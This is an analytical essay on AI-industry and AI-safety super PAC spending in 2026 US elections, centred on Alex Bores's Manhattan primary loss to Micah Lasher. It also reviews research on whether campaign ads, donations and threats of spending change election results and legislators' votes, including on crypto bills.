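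Published totals for the race range from $15 million to $27 million because reporters counted different groups on different dates. Just before the vote, Michigan Public put the two AI networks' spending at more than $15 million and Larsen's at nearly $2 million. Sledge used later filings and found $21.3 million for the two networks, which matches the first two rows of the table. Adding Larsen and DREAM NYC gives the $27 million that Fortune (2026) reported. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) cites a Politico tally of about $18 million for Bores, slightly less than Transformer's figure of more than $19 million.

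These totals exclude Bloomberg's money. With it, outside groups spent at least $18 million supporting Lasher or attacking his main rival, and about $19 million supporting Bores. Bores therefore had little advantage in outside money overall, although he had more than twice as much as his opponents if only the AI totals are counted.

Bores's own campaign had raised $3.7 million by June 3, compared with $2.6 million for Lasher's. Employees of AI companies gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000, according to Transformer. His super PAC allies had spent about $6.5 million by early June, so roughly two-thirds of their $19 million went out in the last few weeks of the race.

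### From the RAISE Act to Palantir

Leading the Future began by attacking Bores over AI. Its first ad was about the RAISE Act, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), a Politico Magazine article. In an early ad, the committee warned that a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules would crush innovation. Before the ads appeared, Bores had told the magazine he was sure the committee wouldn't attack him on AI, because polls showed broad support for AI safety rules.

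Bores was wrong about the first ad but right about most of the campaign. Leading the Future soon attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that many Democrats dislike because it works for the federal immigration agency. It also attacked him for taking donations from Palantir employees and getting help from rival super PACs. Bores, who worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019, says he left because it renewed its immigration contract. He has disputed press reports that complicate this account.

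Bores's time at Palantir was a fair issue in a Democratic primary, but Leading the Future was an odd group to raise it, because one of its announced backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. According to Common Dreams, Lonsdale had dismissed Bores as a "random legislator in New York state" who would make the country lose to China. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Leading the Future "a PAC sponsored by Palantir." This overstates the connection, because Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans had supplied nearly all of the group's money.

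The money for Bores also gave his opponents something to attack. Lasher and Schlossberg focused on Larsen, a crypto billionaire, and claimed that Bores would be a puppet of the crypto industry. Bores answered that a vote for his rivals was a vote for unregulated AI.

### Did the attacks beat him or help him?

The margin was small enough that the ads could have decided the race by moving 2,152 voters, about 2 percent of those who voted, from Bores to Lasher. But Leading the Future's attacks also drew in much of the money that went to Bores, and they made him famous.

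Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups that supported the RAISE Act, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat." Published polls show a large rise, but they also show that Lasher rose just as much:

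| Poll dates | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| March 9–13 | Hart | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| April 16–22 | Honan | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
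| May 6–9 | Hart | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
| May 11–15 | Tavern | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| May 12–14 | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | not given |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| **June 23** | **result** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | |

Most of these pollsters are Democratic firms, and their samples ranged from 300 to 910 voters, so a gap of a few points means little. The earliest poll came almost three months after Leading the Future announced that it was targeting Bores, so the table doesn't show where he stood beforehand. In early February he and Lasher were both polling in single digits, and probably few voters outside their own neighborhoods knew either of them. Lasher then rose to 39 percent without any attacks from the AI industry. Much of Bores's rise may have come from voters starting to pay attention and a famous rival losing support.

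Prediction markets offer better support for Calvin. On Kalshi, a betting exchange, Bores's chance of winning was 10 percent when Leading the Future entered in November and 31 percent the day before the vote, Transformer reports. Lasher's rose from 61 to 68 percent, so Bores gained on him as well as on the rest of the field. Most of Bores's gain came by April, when his chance was already about 30 percent, although Leading the Future had spent only about $2.5 million against him and Bores's allies had yet to spend most of their money. During those months the national press heavily covered AI billionaires' efforts to stop him, attention that a state legislator running for Congress would not normally get.

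Between April and the vote, Leading the Future's spending against Bores more than tripled and his allies' spending grew even faster, while his odds barely moved. The two sides' advertising may have canceled out, or neither may have mattered much by then. The attacks probably helped Bores, mainly through the news coverage they attracted in the first few months. They also led him to talk about AI far more than he might have otherwise, and it isn't clear that this helped him.

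### Why Lasher won

Lasher was the favorite before any of the ads ran. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, and Hochul and Bloomberg also supported him. As Nadler's former aide, he was the obvious choice for voters who had been happy with Nadler for decades. Lasher's main promise was to turn the Democrats into a stronger opposition party, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. In a district this hostile to Trump, that promise probably appealed to more voters than reining in AI companies did.

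Several large unions endorsed Bores, including the city's teachers' union and District Council 37, which represents municipal workers. So did Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side in Congress until she lost to Nadler in 2022, when redistricting put them in the same district. The West Side's candidate won again in 2026, when Lasher comfortably carried the Upper West Side and also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores had expected to do well. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

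Lasher's ties to Nadler and to the Upper West Side explain his win better than the attack ads do. He was already the favorite in November, before Nadler had endorsed him or Leading the Future had run its ads, and his home neighborhood was his strongest area. But the race was close enough that the ads may also have contributed. The ordinary political reasons for his win also include Bloomberg's $10 million.

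### Lasher's own record on AI

Axios reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so it is hard to read his victory as a defeat for AI regulation. He also supports a national moratorium on building data centers and wants limits on the government's use of AI for mass surveillance. Bores's claim that voting for a rival meant voting for unregulated AI was therefore unfair to Lasher. Voters who wanted stronger rules could choose either man, and nearly three-quarters of the electorate chose one of them.

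Leading the Future spent over $8 million on the race, and the seat went to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the bill that made Bores a target. If the group wanted friendlier votes in Congress, it gained very little, but it did keep out the candidate who knew AI policy best and cared about it most. Bores had called for independent testing of the most powerful models and a possible emergency shutdown, and in April he proposed taxing AI companies to pay people who lose work to AI. Lasher's co-sponsorship suggests he would vote for rules like those in the RAISE Act, but supporters of AI safety can't expect him to focus on writing them in his first term.

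Lasher also won without help from either network. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from them on protecting children. That description was loose, since neither company had itself paid for the ads, but attacking both sides did not hurt him politically.

### What each side concluded

After Bores lost, Leading the Future's co-leader Josh Vlasto issued a general statement about working toward a national framework and did not claim credit for the result. Calvin told Axios this showed the committee knew it wasn't responsible for the loss. Vlasto may also have realized that claiming credit would lead Democratic voters to think AI investors had picked their congressman.

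On Encode AI's website, Brad Carson of Public First called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for the broader movement. Calvin argued there that politicians feared Leading the Future when it entered the race but no longer feared it much by the end. Both men have an interest in saying so, and Carson needs donors to believe that $13 million was well spent. They are right that politicians attacked for supporting AI safety can now expect wealthy allies to defend them.

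But Bores's allies spent about $2.40 defending him for every dollar Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future still had $31 million after the second quarter, and countering $31 million in attacks at the same ratio would have cost more than $70 million. It spent most of its later money on likely winners instead. Supporters of AI safety have shown that they can defend one candidate, but they haven't had to defend several at once.

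Bores told supporters that he was disappointed but not discouraged, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*. Transformer concluded that AI was not yet a winning issue, but that opposing the industry might not be catastrophic. A cautious legislator could conclude that supporting an AI bill is safer than writing it or campaigning on it. Lasher cosponsored the same bill as Bores but hadn't written it or built a campaign around it, and Leading the Future did not target him.

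## Does outside spending change who wins?

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races in 2026, including the Bores race. When NDTV Profit carried Bloomberg's count, with two races still uncalled, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won (85 percent), as had 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59 percent). Brad Carson of Public First nevertheless called the election "a crushing blow" to his opponents.

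### Why win rates mislead

As Protect Our Future's record in 2022 showed, a committee that backs favorites can win often without changing any votes. The table below shows the results we would expect if the money had no effect. The candidates' chances and the split between easy and hard races are invented, but they reproduce both networks' results almost exactly.

| Committee | Type of race | Candidates | Chance of winning without help | Expected winners |
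|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | 40 | 95% | 38.0 |
| A | hard | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| **A, total** | | **48** | | **41.2** |
| B | easy | 5 | 95% | 4.8 |
| B | hard | 12 | 45% | 5.4 |
| **B, total** | | **17** | | **10.2** |

Bloomberg's count doesn't show how many candidates on each list ran in safe seats. Spending records suggest that the hypothetical split is roughly right for Leading the Future. Stan reports that most of the group's roughly $10 million in general-election spending went to safe seats.

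A seat can be safe for a party even when the party's primary is wide open. Bores, for instance, lost in a district that Democrats win easily. Committees take real risks when they enter open primaries in such districts and almost none when they back sitting members there, but a count of safe seats combines the two.

Party committees have the opposite problem because they send money where their candidates are in trouble. The Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, spent more than $558 million and lost all of its top five races, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Comparing spending with results across those five states could make Republican ads look harmful even if they helped.

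How well a party does nationally that year also affects who wins. The Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC for renewable energy companies, expected to win 12 or 13 of the 18 races it had entered. After Representative Victoria Spartz lost a historically comfortable Republican seat in Indiana, the PAC emailed reporters, "Tell Victoria Spartz. We want her to know it was us" (Holzman, in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap*). It had spent $2 million there, so it may be right. But it was mostly trying to unseat Republicans in a year of heavy Republican losses, and many of them would have lost without its spending.

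### What the controlled studies found

To measure the effect of money, a researcher has to compare races that are alike except for the spending. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt did this with House candidates who had faced each other more than once between 1972 and 1990. The district and both candidates stayed the same, so he could compare changes in spending with changes in the vote. An extra $100,000 in 1990 dollars gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote.

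People often cite Levitt's study as proof that money hardly matters, which was nearly true for the budgets of the time. But $5 million today is worth about twenty times as much as $100,000 was in 1990. If the effect stayed proportional to spending, $5 million would gain a candidate up to 6.5 points, enough to decide many races. Levitt's data can't show whether it does, because few of his candidates had nearly that much to spend.

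Field experiments solve the problem by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts and comparing how the contacted and uncontacted groups vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. Most tested canvassing, phone calls or mail. Their best estimate was that this contact had zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. They found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some people when an opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked hard to find voters who might care. Campaigns also persuaded people long before the election, but the effect faded by the time people voted.

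In a 2020 paper, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments from the 2016 presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 people watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated commercial. On average, a campaign ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its estimated effect on vote choice was about 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. It made little difference whether the ad attacked or praised a candidate, or who sponsored it. But the ads were about Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and their rivals, and nearly every viewer already had an opinion of these candidates.

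The widest evidence on lesser-known candidates comes from Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*. They matched county election results with counts of television ads in more than 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018. The study relies on the fact that television markets don't follow political boundaries. For example, Indiana and Cambria are neighboring, largely rural counties in Pennsylvania that gave Mitt Romney about the same share of the vote in 2012. Indiana gets its television from Pittsburgh and Cambria from Johnstown and Altoona, so their residents can see different numbers of campaign ads for reasons that have nothing to do with them. If one county moves toward the candidate who advertised more in its market, the ads are the likely cause.

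Comparing neighboring counties also shows how much the raw numbers overstate the effect of ads. In presidential races, a simple analysis links 100 more ads than the opponent to a gain of 0.158 percentage points. The gain between neighboring counties is only 0.018 points, nearly nine-tenths smaller, probably because campaigns advertise most where they expect to do well.

The effect was larger for less prominent offices:

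| Office | Points gained from 100 more ads than the opponent, all counties | Same, neighboring counties only |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| House | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| State attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 |
| State treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 |

Even for these offices, ads rarely decide the result. Going from an extreme disadvantage in ads to an extreme advantage gained a candidate about 0.9 points in a House race and about 1 point in a Senate race. Large advantages are also rare, because the two sides usually match each other's advertising. Vavreck told The New Republic that the effects "are small and go away quickly," but that small effects still count in a close race.

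None of these studies separates super PAC money from the candidates' own. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United* makes it possible to study outside spending directly, because nearly half the states had banned corporate election spending before it and the rest had not. In a 2016 paper, Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams compared state house races in the two groups before and after the ruling. Where it struck down a ban, Republicans' chance of winning a seat rose by about 4 percentage points, and by 10 or more in several states.

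State house races are cheap and get little news coverage, so a large effect there is plausible. But 2010 was a landslide year for Republicans, and if the landslide was stronger in the states that had banned corporate spending, some of those 4 points are due to it. The study also measures what happened when the law changed, so it doesn't show the effect of spending a given amount.

In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues published an analysis of 146 experiments that campaigns had run on their own ads in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 people. Some ads worked better than others, but the usual theories about what makes an ad persuasive were poor at predicting which. A group that can afford to test many ads and then run the best one widely gets more for each dollar, which helps rich committees most. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported on an experiment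 that removed political ads from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Both AI networks bought a lot of online video, but this result comes from a presidential race and may not hold for a little-known House candidate.

### Should money matter more in primaries?

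There are good reasons to expect outside spending to matter more in primaries than in general elections. Most voters in a general election know which party they prefer, and the ballot shows which candidate belongs to it. Primary candidates share a party, so voters need some other reason to choose, and many know nothing about the candidates. Sides and colleagues report that 47 percent of people in one set of surveys couldn't say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15 percent for presidential candidates. The surveys were done around general elections, and voters probably know even less about primary candidates. The same study found that ads reduced these "don't know" answers far more in House races than in presidential ones.

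There is less direct evidence about primaries. Sides and colleagues left primary ads out of their analysis. Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in the few experiments they collected from primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. The effects in the table above, which rise from president down to treasurer, also fit the idea that ads matter more when voters have less information. It is therefore reasonable to infer that money matters more in primaries, but the inference rests mostly on other low-information races.

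The Leading the Future network concentrated on primaries because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

The Illinois Democratic primaries in March seemed a good test of whether outside spending changes who wins, because several seats were open and the fields were crowded. The results were poor for the donors, according to the Associated Press's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who won his House primary. Leading the Future did better with Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman who won the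 nomination for her old seat with about $1 million in support from AI-backed groups.

In another Illinois district, Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent over $1 million to help Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case, and a Public First committee spent about $1 million attacking him. Jackson lost to Donna Miller, which Public First could count as a success. Miller also benefited when Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against another of her rivals. The result alone doesn't show which of this spending affected the outcome, if any did.

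The evidence for spending early is weaker than the evidence for spending in primaries. Sides and colleagues found that summer ads had no effect on November results, while September and October ads had about equal effects. In a 2011 paper, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw reported an experiment from the 2006 Texas governor's race that randomized when and how heavily a candidate's ads ran in each television market. The ads increased support for the candidate, but most of the effect was gone within about a week.

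The advertising studies suggest that a super PAC hoping to persuade voters should save most of its ads for the last weeks before the election. They don't test Eric Neyman's reasons for giving to a campaign early, such as winning endorsements and discouraging rivals.

### What could $5 million buy in a House primary?

In a hypothetical House primary with 80,000 voters, a super PAC spends $5 million on television ads for one candidate, and nobody spends money in response. That is slightly more voters than in the Oregon race Carrick Flynn lost and fewer than in the Manhattan race.

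The easiest way to estimate how many votes spending gains is to divide it by a published cost per vote, but the results here can't be right. Sides and colleagues estimate about $200 per vote in Senate races and $125 in governor's races, and they give no figure for the House. At $200 per vote, the $5 million would produce 25,000 votes, or 31 percent of the electorate. The $10.45 million that Protect Our Future spent supporting Flynn would have produced 52,000 votes, but he received 13,052 in total.

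The method fails because television stations charge advertisers for their whole audience. In a House primary, the super PAC pays to reach viewers who mostly live in another district or can't vote in that party's primary, whereas in a Senate race every voter who sees the ad can vote for the candidate.

The number of ads is a better starting point. If each airing costs $1,000, $5 million buys 5,000 airings. The neighboring-county estimate for House races is 0.084 points per 100 ads, so those ads would gain 4.2 points. In an electorate of 80,000, that is 3,360 votes at almost $1,500 each. If primary voters are as easy to persuade as voters in attorney general races, the rate is 0.192 points per 100 ads, and the same ads would gain 9.6 points, or 7,680 votes at about $650 each. Neyman's April estimate for a donation to Bores was $700 a vote.

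The price of airtime changes the answer a lot:

| Price per airing | Ads bought | Gain at the House rate | Gain at the attorney general rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10,000 | 8.4 points | 19.2 points |
| $1,000 | 5,000 | 4.2 points | 9.6 points |
| $2,500 | 2,000 | 1.7 points | 3.8 points |

The large figures at the top right are not very reliable. In the attorney general races that Sides and colleagues studied, no candidate had an advantage as large as 1,900 ads, so the 19-point gain is right only if the ten-thousandth ad works as well as the first. A New York or Los Angeles campaign would probably face prices at or above those in the bottom row. Super PACs also pay more than candidates, because federal law entitles candidates to a station's lowest rate in the weeks before an election.

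A gain of 4.2 points narrows the gap with the leading rival by 4.2 points if the votes come from minor candidates, and by 8.4 if they all come from the rival. The money changes the winner only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than that. If every result from a 30-point loss to a 30-point win is equally likely, the ads raise the chance of winning by 7 to 14 percentage points, at about $360,000 to $710,000 per point. By this estimate, a super PAC gets less for its money than Neyman's hard-money donors did, even at his highest figure of just under $350,000 per point, though both numbers are too rough for a firm ranking.

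The example's least realistic assumption is that nobody runs opposing ads. The calculation uses only the difference between the two sides' advertising. Outside money in the Bores race was almost evenly matched, so the formula predicts that tens of millions of dollars in ads had almost no net effect.

### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future's biggest general-election gamble was on Darline Graham, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She had held the Senate seat since her brother, Lindsey Graham, died. 이's *친데이터센터 슈퍼팩, 중간선거 공화당 후보 지원 본격화*, a Korean account of New York Times reporting, reports that she treated data centers as a national security priority in the race with China but wanted local communities involved. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, wanted a two-year pause on approving new data centers and called her "Data Center Darline."

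Published figures for the industry's spending on Graham vary widely, mainly because they cover different committees and dates:

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.5 million | ads that Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future, had booked by October 26 |
| over $2 million | American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, alone |
| over $4.1 million | Leading the Future's spending on Graham, as Bloomberg reported it |
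| $4.8 million | American Mission and Building the Future together |

The best total is $4.8 million. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler credit all of it to Building the Future in their Politico report, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, but they also say it went through two campaign arms. UA.News names these as American Mission and Building the Future, which fits the other figures. If American Mission spent over $2 million, Building the Future spent less than $2.8 million, close to its reported $2.5 million. Bloomberg's lower figure may come from earlier filings, since super PACs must report late spending within 24 hours and the total rose until election day.

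In Senate races, where the cost-per-vote method works, $4.8 million would gain 24,000 votes at $200 a vote. South Carolina's last two midterm elections for governor drew about 1.7 million voters each, and at that turnout the ads were worth about 1.4 points. They may well have helped Graham, but she finished with 46.5 percent and needed another 3.5 points to reach half. At the same rate, that would have taken almost $12 million more in advertising, assuming Andrews did not respond.

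### A swing larger than the money

The national swing was many times bigger than any ad effect in the research. Trump carried Texas by almost 14 points in 2024, but the Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton was 12 points behind there with 95 percent of the votes counted, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Humiliated as $500M Midterm Gamble Backfires*. That is a shift of about 26 points in two years, despite more than $200 million from Elon Musk to help Paxton. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm, and The Straits Times reports that the cost of living and the war in Iran had also angered voters.

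The swing is also the simplest explanation for why Republicans backed by the networks lost. Leading the Future backed Graham, Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint, who all lost. Public First also lost with several Republicans but did better with its Democrats, according to UA.News. Stan reports that Fortune looked only at the closest races and found that most Republicans backed by either network had lost, though both networks had Republican winners elsewhere. In those close races, a candidate's party predicted the result better than which network had paid for the ads.

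Senator-elect Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024 after Fairshake spent more than $40 million opposing him, and that result made the committee's reputation. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat him, and he won. Crypto and AI committees put about $40 million behind his opponent, the Republican senator Jon Husted, according to Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*. Brown faced different opponents, so the comparison is less clean than Levitt's repeat contests. But he ran in the same state against more crypto money and did better, and the obvious difference is that 2026 was a good year for Democrats. The 2024 result is therefore weaker evidence that Fairshake can remove a senator than it is usually taken to be.

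A national swing can't explain every defeat. Representative Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a fellow Democrat. California's primary system lets two candidates from one party meet in November. Guardrails Alliance had spent over $1 million against Gomez, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports, and $300,000 supporting Gonzalez-Torres. Voters couldn't use party to choose between them, which is when outside money should have the most influence. Gonzalez-Torres may have won anyway, because incumbents were vulnerable that year and she was the insurgent. Still, of the AI groups' 2026 results, this one best fits the research on when money can change a winner.

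## Does election money change what legislators do?

Election money can affect policy in four ways. It can put different people in office, get donors a hearing, change how legislators vote, or make legislators too nervous to propose a bill at all. Each effect would leave different evidence:

| Effect | What would show it | Why it is hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| different people in office | the winner votes differently from how the loser would have voted | the loser never gets to vote |
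| access | officials meet donors more readily than similar people who don't give | donors and officials often agree already |
| changed votes | a legislator votes in a way she wouldn't have without the money | groups give to legislators who already support them |
| deterrence | legislators drop or soften bills because a group might spend against them | a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record |

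### Why donations explain so few votes

In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC donations and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the tests, donations had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's position.

They also ran their own test, using the scores that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members for their votes from 1978 to 1994. In the simplest comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect disappeared when they compared each member only with the same member in other years. Changing the party that held the seat moved the score by more than 30 points.

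By that measure, an election that flips a seat matters far more than donations to whoever holds it. A primary changes much less, because the candidates belong to the same party. In the Manhattan primary, Bores and Lasher had both sponsored the RAISE Act.

The three researchers thought interest groups had little leverage because candidates can replace a group's check with money from individuals, while voters and party members can end a candidate's career. This would also explain why companies give so little. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) reports that the federal sugar program was worth more than $1 billion to American producers in 1998, but the industry's PACs gave only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. If donations reliably bought policy at that price, most large companies would give far more.

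These findings come from a period when federal law capped most of the money. A senator can ignore the loss of a $5,000 check more easily than a $10 million advertising campaign against them. Most of the studies also count only final votes, so they miss changes to a bill's text, such as those that mattered to AI companies when Governor Hochul had New York's RAISE Act weakened before she signed it.

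Studies of committee work find more influence than studies of votes. Earlier research had found that donations had little effect on votes, but in 1990 Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that, in three House committees, donations went with more work on bills by members who already agreed with the donors. Donors seem to know that committee work matters, since companies tend to cut donations to legislators who lose a seat on a committee that regulates them.

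More recent work also links money to votes on financial regulation. In *Move Fast and Break Everything*, Ferguson, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize their earlier study of House Democrats who voted for the Dodd-Frank banking reforms and later had chances to weaken them. Each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds of a vote to weaken the reforms. Because all of these members had first supported the law, this is better evidence than a study of a single vote, though donors may still have picked the members they expected to switch.

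### Do donors get meetings?

The best evidence on access comes from an experiment that Kalla and Broockman (2016) ran with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, and reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, the group wanted 191 House members, all from one party, to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. It emailed each office to request a meeting with about a dozen local supporters, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The emails to a third of the offices, chosen at random, called these people donors, while the other emails called them constituents.

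| Most senior person the office offered | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| the member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| the member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Describing people as donors barely changed whether they got a meeting, but it changed whom they met. The middle two gaps would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The sizes of the gaps are rough estimates, because 12.5 percent is only eight offices and 2.4 percent is three. The emails didn't claim that anyone had given to the member they were trying to meet, so a large donor to that member's own campaign would probably get better access.

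The experiment provides almost no evidence about what the meetings achieved. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, the same proportion in each group, and some of them had never answered the email.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that officials treated donors better. But the law requires officials to answer records requests, while members of Congress can refuse meetings, so the congressional experiment is the closer comparison for AI policy.

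Access matters most before a bill's wording is settled. Few members of Congress know much about frontier AI, so a lobbyist who can explain what an audit involves may shape the text without changing anyone's opinion. Both AI networks can offer that help, and so can companies that spend nothing on elections. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) lists lobbying, charitable giving and hiring former officials among the ways large companies gain influence besides election spending.

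### How a threat can work without being carried out

In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a group can gain influence that doesn't show up in its spending by threatening to fund a candidate's opponent. Suppose a group offers the stronger of two candidates $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Refusing would leave her $12,000 worse off relative to her opponent, so the group has as much influence over her as an ordinary $12,000 contribution would buy. The weaker candidate also has a reason to cooperate, because if he refuses, the group will give his opponent $10,000 instead of $2,000. That threat is worth another $8,000, so the group gets $20,000 worth of support while spending $2,000.

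The model predicts that a group with one narrow interest will give to only one side of a race, usually the likely winner. Donations in House races from 1984 to 1990 fit both predictions, and so does the AI networks' preference for safe seats in 2026. But a group that only wanted access to winners would also choose safe seats, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone felt threatened. The model also implies that legal limits on donations weaken threats. Super PACs have no such limits, so their threats should be stronger than any in the House data.

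### Did fear of Fairshake pass the crypto bills?

Fairshake is the usual example of a threat that worked. After the House passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, Common Dreams' *102 House Democrats, Including Jeffries, Help GOP Send Crypto Bill* quoted a critic as saying that "Congress surrendered to the onslaught of crypto political spending." But Congress has voted on several crypto bills since 2024, with different results. FIT21 and its successor, the CLARITY Act, would divide oversight of crypto trading between two federal agencies.

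| Date | Vote | Result | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | FIT21, House | passed | 71 |
| June 2025 | GENIUS, Senate | passed, 68–30 | 18 |
| July 2025 | GENIUS, House | passed, 308–122 | 102 |
| July 2025 | CLARITY, House | passed, 294–134 | 78 |
| May 2026 | CLARITY, Senate Banking Committee | approved, 15–9 | 2 |
| September 2026 | CLARITY, Senate motion to take up the bill | failed, 49–50, with 60 needed | 0 |

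Fairshake's election wins did not decide whether the GENIUS Act passed the Senate. Its biggest success in 2024 was replacing Sherrod Brown, a critic of crypto, with a supporter, but the bill had eight votes to spare. Brown would also have lost his position as chair of the Banking Committee even if he had been reelected, because Republicans won the Senate by more than one seat.

The House votes also give little sign that members became more afraid of Fairshake. Democratic support rose only from 71 votes for FIT21, which passed before the 2024 election made Fairshake famous, to 78 for CLARITY, which came afterwards. Axios' *House passes sweeping crypto market structure bill* (2025) reports that Fairshake announced in the week of the CLARITY vote that it had $141 million ready for 2026. GENIUS won 24 more Democratic votes than CLARITY on the same day, though members faced the same super PAC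 on both.

The Senate vote on GENIUS fits the deterrence theory better. A threat should work best on senators who will face voters soon. In the roll call that White posted, five of the nine Democratic caucus members who planned to run again in 2026 voted yes. All four who were retiring voted no, and 13 of the other 34 voted yes. Gary Peters of Michigan voted with the industry in 2024 to overturn an accounting rule for crypto, then voted against GENIUS after announcing his retirement. But Chuck Schumer, who wasn't retiring, voted the same way both times. The groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

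Ferguson and colleagues measured the link between crypto money and votes for 212 House Democrats. They counted direct donations plus outside spending for a member, minus spending against her. Each additional $1,000 raised the odds of a yes vote on GENIUS by about 0.2 percent. At that rate, $100,000 would move a member from a 50 percent chance of voting yes to about 55 percent, and four out of five Democrats had received less than that. Ideology mattered much more. Being 0.1 more conservative, on a scale from about −1 to 1, raised a Democrat's likelihood of voting yes by as much as roughly $500,000 more in crypto money. For CLARITY, the estimated effect of money was about half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

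The money may not have caused even this small effect, because crypto donors prefer to give to legislators who already like crypto. The totals also run through the end of July 2025, so some of the money may have arrived after the votes.

President Trump's influence is a better explanation for the Republican votes. He and his family had invested in crypto, he wanted both bills, and his appointees had already relaxed the Securities and Exchange Commission's approach to the industry. Only two Republican senators opposed GENIUS. The banks' position may explain some of the Democratic votes. Interest on stablecoins would have drawn deposits away from banks, and GENIUS appeared to stop issuers from paying it. Ferguson and colleagues think this persuaded banking groups not to fight the bill hard.

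In 2026 the crypto industry lost that advantage. Fairshake had $165 million by May, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), but seven weeks before the midterms no Democratic senator voted to take up CLARITY. Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, each of whom Fairshake had supported with about $10 million in 2024, had voted for GENIUS but opposed the motion, as did both Democrats who had backed CLARITY in committee. The dispute was over ethics rules for officials who own crypto and whether stablecoins could pay rewards, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Clarity Act* (2026). Trump's own holdings made the ethics rules a matter of principle for Democrats, and banks were lobbying on stablecoin rewards.

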